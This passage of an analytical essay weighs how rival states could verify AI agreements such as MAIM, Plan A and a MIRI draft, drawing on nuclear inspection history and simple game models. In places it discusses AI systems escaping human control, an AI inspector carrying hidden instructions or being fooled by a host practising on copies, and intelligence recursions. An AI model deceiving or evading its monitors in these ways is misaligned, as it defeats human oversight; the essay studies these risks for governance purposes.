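Even a friendly inspection of AI companies gave the inspectors limited information. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, describes on Planned Obsolescence how it studied OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question in METR's questionnaire had to be obviously connected to the risk that the companies' AI systems would escape human control, so METR couldn't simply ask them to describe their training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of Cotra's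 compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

METR also tried placing someone inside a company. For three weeks, that employee had to keep everything about the exercise secret, even from a manager. If outside evaluators get such limited access from companies that agreed to cooperate, a foreign government is unlikely to get more unless companies and states become willing to accept much more than they do now.

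### Examining code and models

Inspectors would learn the most from access to the code and models. They could repeat parts of a training run, check whether the software lets AI systems launch their own experiments, and test what a model can do. They would still need the traffic records to confirm that the code they saw was the code that ran.

Even full access would leave much unknown. Scher and colleagues point out that training determines hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and that nobody can look at them and say with certainty how a model would act in a new situation. Inspectors might therefore establish that a model has no dangerous ability they can detect with today's tests, but they could not promise that it will stay harmless after further training. They also could not tell from the code what a government plans to do with it.

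Developers and some outside evaluators already test models, so parts of this method are ready. The method still lacks a way to give a rival the result without also giving it the code.

### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

The AI inspector that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is meant to solve this problem. It would run inside the host's data centre, read code that no foreign inspector may see, and report only whether the project complies. Each yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so 1,000 verdicts would carry 125 bytes, far too little to leak a model's weights. But if the rival chooses the question, even one answer could reveal a valuable secret, such as whether the code uses a particular method. Both sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

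Cankaya's isolated computers are similar to this idea. Ordinary software could check that a record matches its hash. An AI system could in principle also judge less clear-cut evidence, such as whether a set of experiments amounts to a recursion.

The host would need to trust the inspector not to leak secrets, and the rival would need to trust the inspector not to approve everything. Cankaya assumes that neither state will trust advanced chips made by the other, so each would check the results on its own hardware. Simple components that both can examine would control what leaves the room, and guards and cameras would protect the equipment.

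If the inspector is an AI, both sides also need to trust the model. The host may suspect that a model trained by the rival has hidden instructions to steal secrets, while the rival may suspect that one trained by the host overlooks violations. They could train a model together and both examine it, but the host could then practise on a copy until it found a way to fool the inspector. Cankaya warns more generally that attackers can secretly test their methods on replicas.

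A host might also give the inspector incomplete or altered files, include material written to mislead it, or do the forbidden work at a secret site. Traffic records would help detect altered files but not a secret site, so the inspector could certify only the projects it was shown.

A verdict of "no" would cause a different problem, because the host would have nothing specific to answer and the rival would have no evidence to show its allies. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure for revealing more information in stages until they can tell whether cheating or a technical fault caused the verdict. A host might therefore keep its secrets as long as it passed inspections, but have to reveal some to clear itself of a false accusation.

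This could happen often. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened two million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce about 730 false alarms a year. If the host cheated once that year and the system caught it, only one alarm in 731 would be real. A government would soon destroy the agreement if it treated every alarm as cheating, but it would miss the real violation if it dismissed them all. The website Algorism, in an otherwise admiring essay on a plan for US–Chinese monitoring, adds that people would still have to judge whether an anomaly was an accounting error or a covert project.

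### Arnold's four problems

These errors are especially dangerous if states are ready to attack based on what they observe. In his AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes under MAIM.

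The most basic problem is that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. But a rival enforcing a low limit on chip use would probably still have noticed R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what their draft would allow. A rival could have missed it by assuming that only the very largest projects mattered.

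A company could also make a sudden breakthrough and use it before a rival's spies understood what had happened. Continuous monitoring would help more than occasional visits, but only if governments could decide quickly. Arnold fears that uncertainty could push both sides to attack first, because each might expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough.

The work is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and several more in Europe, many with staff and sites in different places. This is a serious problem for spies who want to follow the research, but less so for inspectors who follow chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that states could declare.

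Arnold's last reason is that monitoring a project is hard to separate from stealing from it, which gives the monitored state a reason to hide its progress or spread false information. Agreed inspections could limit what each side sees, but states that distrusted the inspections would probably keep spying.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would watch each other nervously even without MAIM, which at least adds verification, discussion of redlines and limited steps before a large attack. They seem right about where the danger comes from, but that doesn't show that MAIM handles it well. Bad information does more harm to a strategy of attacking the right project at the right time than to one of making a state's own systems more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja also count verification among MAIM's benefits, though most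 of the necessary tools are still drafts or prototypes.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for mutual monitoring is Plan A, from *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal's release on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

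The *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates two kinds of data centre. Inference sites may run only approved models, and only checked outputs may leave. Research sites may train new models. American and Chinese auditors use their own monitoring devices to make sure the companies at these sites keep full logs.

The group's preferred version goes much further than inspection by a rival. Almost all code, experiments and training results would become public. Anyone could buy computing time at the research sites and experiment on the latest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers. The weights and some of the data would stay secret, because a stolen model could help covert projects and criminals.

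The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, which is meant to help protect the weights. This limit is weak on its own, because a thief who could use the whole connection could send out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in less than 12 days. The plan also copies all outgoing data to a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. Methods are much harder to keep secret than models, because a thief could send out a few megabytes of code in seconds.

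The AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak to covert projects under full research transparency. It guesses 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and only edited reports came out, and 14% if researchers and auditors could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. It says its members are not security experts and invites better estimates. It still prefers full transparency because it worries more about governments regulating AI badly than about covert projects.

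The argument for that choice is strong. Companies race to find better algorithms partly because they can keep them from competitors. If every discovery became public immediately, a company would gain much less by taking a dangerous shortcut. Full transparency also changes the problem of theft that Arnold describes, since a rival doesn't need to steal research that anyone can read. But the host would give up the secrets it wanted to protect.

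Cotra supports full research transparency for a different reason. Outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which information might matter, and they could discuss their findings with anyone. If a company broke the spirit of a vague rule, its competitors' researchers could notice and say so. Transparency would also make it harder for a company to train secret loyalties into an AI system that a government depends on. Cotra accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely.

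Accounts of how many chips Plan A would cover differ slightly. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* puts the target at about 99% of the world's AI compute, while Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, gives 98.5% of chips. In a world with 100 million advanced chips, the first figure would leave about one million unaccounted for and the second would leave 1.5 million, or 50% more.

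Accounts of how ready the technology is also differ. Astral Codex Ten describes it as one or two years away, but Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist, and core work on physical inspections, leaks and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that research now could reduce the expense and security concerns of later agreements.

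### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, would stop most of the research that Plan A would publish. The two proposals differ mainly in what a state has to prove:

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large new models | Allowed at monitored research sites | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Research towards superintelligence | Mostly public, with agreed limits | Prohibited |
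| Main evidence | Traffic records and public research logs | Chip monitoring, interviews, whistleblowers and espionage |
| What a state must prove | That its research stays within the rules | That the prohibited research isn't happening |

A ban on large training runs is easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors don't need to understand the newest methods if nobody may use them. The AI Futures Project notes that states could enforce such a ban through declarations and physical inspections, without sharing their algorithms. The MIRI draft also gives a rival a clearer red line than a ban on "dangerous research" would.

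The ban on research is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues include it because a limit on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that remain legal, since such methods would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But this would not reveal a discovery that a team kept on paper. This is less of a problem under Plan A because researchers would have a legal place to work, though ideas would also circulate more widely, which would help any covert team.

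Both proposals combine inspections with other means of enforcement. Under the MIRI draft, states could respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually disrupt the project. One part of Plan A, as Friedman describes it, is even closer to MAIM. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be vulnerable to attack by design. He objects that this might tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm.

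### Why a state would keep complying

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that monitoring can detect violations but can't give states a reason to comply. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing might see it as containment, and better inspections would not settle that disagreement.

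He also rejects the claim that verification could work without trust, because states would have to trust the first declarations of how much compute exists, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* similarly objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what is happening but not how they would decide what to do about it.

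The objection is strongest against a plan that assumes two governments are already willing to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja do give states a motive to cooperate, the fear of sabotage. Inspections can also strengthen an existing motive if each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. But fear of sabotage also gives a guilty state a reason to admit inspectors and hope they miss something.

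Friedman would have states start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited access to declared civilian data centres and running shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities. States could do much of this with methods that exist in 2026. These steps would reveal far less than an AI inspector or open research, and would probably be too little to reassure a government that already suspected a secret bid for dominance.

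## Would a state that opened its projects be left alone?

A rival can sabotage a host's project even after it passes inspection. A host that expects this has no reason to admit inspectors, however much it fears sabotage.

Every threat comes with a promise, which the political scientist Reid Pauly sums up in the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* as "if you comply, I will not harm you". The target has to believe both, but steps that make the threat more believable, such as moving bombers into range, tend to make the promise less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024).

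Threats often fail. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on coercion, Pauly cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% and 31% of the time. He thinks many fail because the target has no assurance that it will be spared if it complies. The counts alone can't show this, because targets also resist when they think a threat is a bluff or a demand is too big.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a clearer example. Criminals linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. After a week, only about 300 had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book. Victims knew the threat was real because their files were already locked, but they had little reason to think that paying would unlock them.

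A state may expect punishment even if it complies. It may fear that the threatening state will punish it over other grievances, that one of that state's allies will attack on its own, or that compliance will reveal something that prompts new demands. Pauly thinks the threatening state can reduce each fear by tying each demand to a separate punishment, restraining its allies, and showing the target how much it already knows, so that the target learns that confessing won't make things worse.

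A state that demands AI inspections would find it hard to share what it knows, because it wants the inspections to learn what it doesn't know. Sharing might also expose its spies.

### When a stronger threat gets less

The worked example assumed that the rival would spare any project that passed. Suppose the host isn't sure of that. Let r be the chance of an attack if it refuses inspection, and b the chance of an attack after a clean report. With the original numbers, a harmless host should admit inspectors if it would lose less through disclosure than

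40r − 38b − 2.

The 2 is for false alarms.

| The rival's threat | Chance of attack after refusal | Chance of attack after a clean report | Most the host should be willing to lose by disclosing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 14 |
| Stronger, promise still believable | 80% | 10% | 26 |
| Stronger, promise badly damaged | 80% | 60% | 7 |

A host may open its projects even if it sees a 10% chance that the rival will break its promise to leave them alone, and it will accept a bigger risk when refusing is more dangerous. But if a stronger threat also makes betrayal look likely, the host becomes less willing to disclose than it was under the milder threat.

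In the example, a rival has no reason to attack after a clean report. It would lose 20 by attacking and avert an expected loss of only about 14, so it should hold back even if it had promised nothing. Pauly borrows a distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Oye between an extortionist, who says "do this or else", and an explainer, who says "if you do this, I'll have no need to hurt you". If an inspection really settled the rival's fear, the rival's promise not to attack would be the explainer's kind, which is much easier to believe.

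A state that opened its project might still be attacked, because its rival may also benefit from crippling a harmless one. If stopping a harmless project were worth more than about 9 to the rival, which is less than a tenth of what it would lose to a successful bid for dominance, it would attack even after a clean report. Two states that compete in AI commercially and militarily may well gain that much from setting each other back.

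### Iraq: inspections without relief

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under the supervision of UN inspectors. In return, the ban on its oil exports would end. Iraq admitted the inspectors and destroyed its programmes, but it never gave a full account of them. Pauly finds from recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings that Iraq consistently admitted only what it thought the other side already knew.

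Iraqi leaders gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. They had some grounds for this. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If he was right, he had little reason to keep the inspectors.

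The inspections also became a source of intelligence for a possible attacker. The UN commission depended on governments for experts, equipment and information. In early 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. A few weeks earlier, after the inspectors had withdrawn, the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets belonged to the organisations that protected Saddam. Inspectors had studied these organisations because they also helped to hide weapons. It's hard to tell how much the inspections influenced the choice of targets. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, the accusation now looked at least partly right, and that commission never went back.

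Under threat of invasion, Iraq let in a new UN team at the end of 2002. The team found no stockpiles of banned weapons and wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. According to Pauly, Iraqi officials had told visitors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, days earlier that "nothing you or we can do will stop it".

Iraq's early concealment was a good reason to distrust its later declarations, and it had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, so it could not prove that they were gone. But an inspection could hardly have saved Saddam from a government that wanted him out of power whatever the inspectors found.

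### Libya: a promise that lasted eight years

In secret talks that began in 2003, the United States and Britain wanted Libya to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Pauly accepts that the invasion of Iraq, often credited with frightening Muammar Qaddafi into agreeing, made him more willing to gamble on a deal. But Pauly finds that it also made Qaddafi more afraid that his opponents would attack even after he disarmed. He asked for more assurance as the threat grew.

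The Americans and British reassured Qaddafi gradually. They kept people who might have wrecked the deal out of the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold Libya nuclear equipment, so Qaddafi could see that a confession would add little to what they already knew. In December 2003 Libya publicly renounced its weapons programmes. It opened its weapons sites to foreign experts and let them ship centrifuge parts and bomb designs to the United States, and Western governments lifted most of their sanctions.

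In 2011, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Pauly counts this as a broken assurance. A defender of the intervention could answer that nobody had promised to let Qaddafi do as he liked to his own people, and that the intervention had nothing to do with his old weapons programmes. Other governments mostly paid attention to the outcome. In 2018 North Korean state media described the United States as having "coaxed" Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force".

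Few Libyan records survive, so this account relies heavily on the memories of American and British participants, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy. Still, the case seems to show that patient reassurance can secure a deal that threats alone could not. It also shows that a promise may offer little protection under different leaders in a crisis nobody foresaw.

### Iran: from the 2015 deal to closed sites

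Iran is the most useful of the three cases because it made concessions both with and without assurances. In 2003, with American troops next door in Iraq, it scaled back its work on a nuclear weapon although nobody had promised it anything. Pauly treats this as evidence that a severe enough threat can succeed with very little assurance. But Iran gave up only part of the programme and moved the rest underground or into work it could more easily deny. If a threat had the same result in AI, the rival that made it would know less about the project than before.

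The 2015 agreement went much further. Iran accepted closer inspections and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that a bomb needs. Pauly notes that Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which is odd if threats produce concessions. The Obama administration had also separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could expect sanctions relief in return for nuclear concessions alone.

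The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran's envoy counts 16 such reports in a row, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. President Trump still withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The agreement had a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke it, but Iran's main remedy against an American withdrawal was to stop complying, which it began to do in 2019. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

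On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports that Iran had agreed to let inspectors into a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and cancelled the visit after the attack. Being partly open to inspectors and about to give them more access did not protect Iran. But because Iran had not recently passed an inspection, the strikes don't show how a state that had passed one would be treated.

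Since then, inspectors have not entered any of the seven sites that were attacked. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* adds that a second war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June 2026 it briefly looked as if inspections might resume. The American and Iranian presidents had signed an interim memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying of the inspections, "This is going to happen." Iran's foreign ministry had denied the day before that any inspection of the bombed sites was scheduled.

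By mid-November inspectors still hadn't seen them. They had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, and that month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Iran's explanation is almost a textbook statement of the assurance dilemma. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. According to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded details of its sites. He also asked whether inspectors' information could guide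 new strikes, according to Al-Ahed News.

Russia and China have backed this position. Sputnik's *Iran, Russia, China Demand Guarantees Against Further Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports a joint demand in September. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that in November the three states made full inspections depend on "credible assurances" that neither attacks nor threats would recur. All of these outlets favour one side, and a government that was hiding uranium would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out. The statements are therefore good evidence of Iran's official position but not of its motives.

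The attackers lost information regardless of Iran's motives. Before June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's uranium stockpile to within a kilogram, but at the end of 2026 it could not say where the uranium was. A state thinking of sabotaging a partly open AI project would likewise have to consider that it might see much less of whatever replaces it. The worked example leaves out this risk.

### Two states that can hurt each other

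Iraq and Libya could do little to punish a broken promise. The United States and China each have more reason to keep their word, because the other could punish them severely through sabotage, trade or military force. Pauly similarly suggests that the dilemma may be worse when one state dominates the world and no other can restrain it.

The Cuban missile crisis supports this. The United States threatened to invade Cuba but promised not to if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. It also secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey, and many accounts treat that trade as decisive. But Pauly cites research in Russian archives indicating that Khrushchev was ready to settle for the non-invasion promise alone. The United States has not invaded Cuba since, perhaps partly because the Soviet Union could have retaliated elsewhere.

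Japan in 1941 was strong enough to hit back, but the United States still gave it little reason to think that concessions would bring relief. The United States had cut off Japan's oil to stop its expansion. When Japan offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions, and in late November he added ten further demands. Japan's leaders came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose war. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains the decisions of a fanatical, militaristic government. But the case suggests that a state's ability to retaliate makes a failed assurance more dangerous without guaranteeing that the coercing state will give a good one.

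Retaliation also gives less protection in the case of AI, because the victim of a broken promise may not know whom to punish. Anonymous sabotage can still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it makes a promise not to attack much harder to enforce. If a training run failed a month after a clean inspection, the host might be unable to tell whether the rival, some third state or an ordinary fault was responsible. The rival could therefore cheat without being punished, or keep its promise and be blamed for an accident.

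Great powers also have the more familiar advantage of keeping their nuclear weapons. Qaddafi gave up a programme that might eventually have protected him. China or the United States would be opening only its data centres, so a broken promise would be a serious loss but probably not a fatal one. This holds only while its missiles still deter attack, and a state facing a rival's superintelligence would doubt that they do.

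### Agreeing on a line

An inspection report can protect a host only if both sides know what the inspectors are looking for. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the redline. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of MAIM, objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. A company might use AI systems for autonomous programming, which everybody accepts, and then use the same systems to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. The rival would have to notice the change, be sure of it and respond before the weapon was ready.

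Hendrycks and Khoja think Abecassis fears a recursion lasting days to weeks. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. If the time proved shorter, they argue, states could use the transparency they had already built to agree on an earlier redline. This fallback is sensible, but it requires the states to discover that they had overestimated the time before anyone starts a recursion.

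Abecassis has another objection, which applies even to a recursion that takes years. AI systems contribute a little more to research with each new model, so a company could approach full autonomy in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Suppose AI systems did half of a laboratory's research one year, 70% the next and 90% the year after, while a researcher still signed off on each experiment. It isn't obvious when a recursion would have begun. Developers also can't predict reliably what a new model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training it, so a host might start a recursion without meaning to.

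In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous redlines. They point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. States could begin with a vague line, clarify it in continuing talks and, if the talks failed, use small acts of sabotage as a warning.

But a vague line does little to reassure a host. In law, courts decide what "reasonable" means, and a defendant they acquit goes free, whereas a host would have to rely on the judgement of the government that threatened it. The proposed warning is also an attack, possibly on a project whose owners thought they were obeying the rules. Roosevelt deliberately kept Japan uncertain about his oil policy, and the Japanese assumed the worst.

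Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could see both, and a host state would know whether it was safe from sabotage. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. The proposal is meant to stop advanced AI development altogether rather than make it safer, so the leading companies would have to give up most of what openness was supposed to let them keep.

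States might do better to set two thresholds. The first would be early and precise, such as a certain amount of compute at one site, and a state that crossed it would have to admit inspectors. Only crossing a later threshold would justify sabotage. A state would then know that it was safe below the first threshold and could stay safe between the two by admitting inspectors. The second threshold would still be hard to define, but fewer projects would be near it.

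### No attack, and no endless demands

A rival that promised not to attack a project after it passed inspection would have to specify how long the promise lasted. A project can change a great deal in a few months, so the natural arrangement is for the promise to hold as long as the inspections continue.

The agreement would also have to cover covert sabotage, which may be harder to give up than missile strikes. In war games that Abecassis has watched, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly while both continued developing AI, though he notes that this is a small sample. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a military cyber command will readily prepare attacks on a rival's AI data centres even when little is at stake, because such preparation is its job. A host would therefore probably find the rival's malicious software in its networks at some point after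 the agreement. The two governments would need to decide beforehand whether planting such software was a breach or only using it was.

The United States and China can't promise much on behalf of other states. In 2015, the Americans had to worry that Israel, which wasn't part of the talks with Iran, would attack Iran on its own. Similarly, Russia might sabotage an American AI project that China had agreed to spare. China could at least promise not to help Russia or share what its inspectors learned. Without that promise, a host would have to assume that every inspector was reporting to all of the rival's allies.

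Limits on further demands may be just as important. A rival that has seen a host give way once might next ask for source code, a slower schedule or trade concessions. Following Pauly's advice, the two sides would tie the threat of sabotage only to the inspections, keep it separate from export controls and territorial disputes, and list what inspectors may ask for.

Such a list couldn't stay fixed, though. If developers learned to train powerful models on fewer chips, the rival would have a good reason to inspect smaller sites. The host would have to work out whether the rival was making a new request because the technology had changed or because it wanted more concessions. Requiring both sides to agree to any change would protect the host, but it would also let a host that was cheating block the checks that might catch it. A neutral technical panel might help, though both governments would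 have to trust its members.

### Is protecting a data centre a breach?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. Under that agreement, a state that hardened a facility against attack would be in breach even if the project inside was harmless, because attack is the only penalty for cheating and the state would have escaped it.

A host that doubts its rival's promise to leave it alone has good reason to harden its facilities, because staying exposed means relying on the rival's word. But the rival may take hardening as proof of bad intentions and attack while it still can. Iran reacted to danger in 2003 partly by going underground, and its opponents then had a less visible programme to worry about.

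Any arrangement would have to allow some protection. Both governments want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, and the encryption and staff checks that stop thieves also stop saboteurs. Requiring companies to leave their networks open to foreign intelligence services would be absurd. An arrangement could more realistically restrict burying large sites, surrounding them with air defences or spreading a training run over undeclared locations. A rival could see at least the first two from outside.

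Burying a data centre takes years, which would give the rival time to complain, negotiate and if necessary threaten, whereas sabotage could take a day. The host is therefore more exposed to a sudden betrayal than the rival, and it might reasonably ask for a way to limit the damage, such as being allowed to keep secure backup copies of its models. After an attack it would still have its work, but it would need to replace the chips before it could run a recursion, so the threat of sabotage would remain largely effective.

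Improved software security is the hardest case. An honest company could undo the bargain just by fixing its bugs. Fixing them is harmless in itself and would be hard to ban, and the rival might not notice the improvement until its sabotage tools stopped working.

### What the leading state would have to promise

A rival that agreed to leave a project alone would be betting that it could tolerate the project's success, so the leading state has to make a promise too. Patell and Guest study how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it became able to. They call using AI this way "trampling" and the policy of not doing so "restraint".

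Part of the argument is a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader promises restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack now or wait. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to keep its word. Let V be what dominance is worth to an aggressive leader, and m the penalty for breaking the promise. The promise can keep the peace only if

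m ≥ V.

If dominance were worth 200 to the leader, a penalty of 20 in lost reputation would not deter it. With a penalty of 200 or more, both kinds of leader would make the promise and keep it. The rival could then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faced.

Spending money to look peaceful doesn't work in this game, whether the leader pays at once or in instalments, because an aggressive leader would pay the same amount and wait. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that the leader recovers by behaving well. For example, the leader could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a leader strong enough to overpower its rivals might also retake the chips by force, although it would have to strike the adversary and the host country at once.

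Another approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is to make trampling impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, or that refuse to design such weapons whoever asks. Engineers might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. If these measures worked, the leader's later intentions would hardly matter.

None of this is close to ready. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would need to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others. Ordinary scientific research might produce a decisive weapon without anyone asking an AI system for one. A system that followed all the rules might still help build a successor that didn't. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation could refuse to build a successor that lacked the same limits, but this mechanism could also lock in bad rules.

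The steps the United States could take soon are weaker. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more say over the first use of force. American law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions can leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing those exceptions. They don't expect any one of these measures to be enough, but hope that several together might be.

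Any such promise could fail because of a power shift, in which the leader becomes too strong for the penalty to deter it, or a type shift, in which its government changes. The American promise to Iran lasted three years and the one to Libya eight, and the temptation to break them was far weaker than a decisive strategic advantage would create. Continuing diplomacy can at least show that the present government still intends to keep its promise.

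However, the promise may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might expect to catch up, and would then need protection only until it did. A few years of reasonably believable restraint could be worth having.

The leading state can show restraint fairly convincingly today by leaving a data centre unhardened, because the data centre is valuable and the rival could destroy it if the leader broke its word. This will no longer be convincing once the AI inside the data centre gives its owner the means to defend it.

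## How long could mutual transparency last as AI advances?

Two rival states that pause a dangerous line of AI research and allow inspections can still buy chips. If either secretly restarts the research two years later, it will have far more compute than when the pause began and will get further before the other can react. An arrangement that was safe at first may therefore be unsafe by its third year, even if both states have obeyed it.

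In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long two rivals could keep up a monitored pause like the one in Plan A. One country leads the other by six months. Both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. Either might cheat, and the other can respond only if it finds out within the response window. If the follower cheats, the window closes when the follower catches up with the paused leader.

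### Deterring cheats at a price both will pay

The model is a game with four steps:

1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring.
3. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If only one advances, the monitoring may expose it in time, and the other country can resume the race. Otherwise the cheat breaks out, meaning that it gains a strategic advantage while the other waits.

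Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances undetected while the other pauses, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. These scores combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control, the chance of an AI catastrophe and the expense of development. In a race, for example, surviving with half the control is worth 3 to each country, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and development subtracts 0.8, so each country scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, both countries would cheat, because advancing gives each a higher score whatever the other does.

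Monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month while a country is cheating, and w the length of the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw), so a country does at least as well by complying if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

This simplifies to m × w ≥ 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.032. That gives about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to deter cheating because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds.

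Monitoring also can't lower either country's payoff so much that it prefers racing. Each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, and cooperating is otherwise worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept m above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

Even when the agreement meets both conditions, a country that cheated anyway could succeed most of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheat at the start of the pause would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. The agreement therefore suits governments that expect each other to respond to incentives, but it would do little to reassure one that feared the other's leader was reckless.

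### Why the window shrinks during a pause

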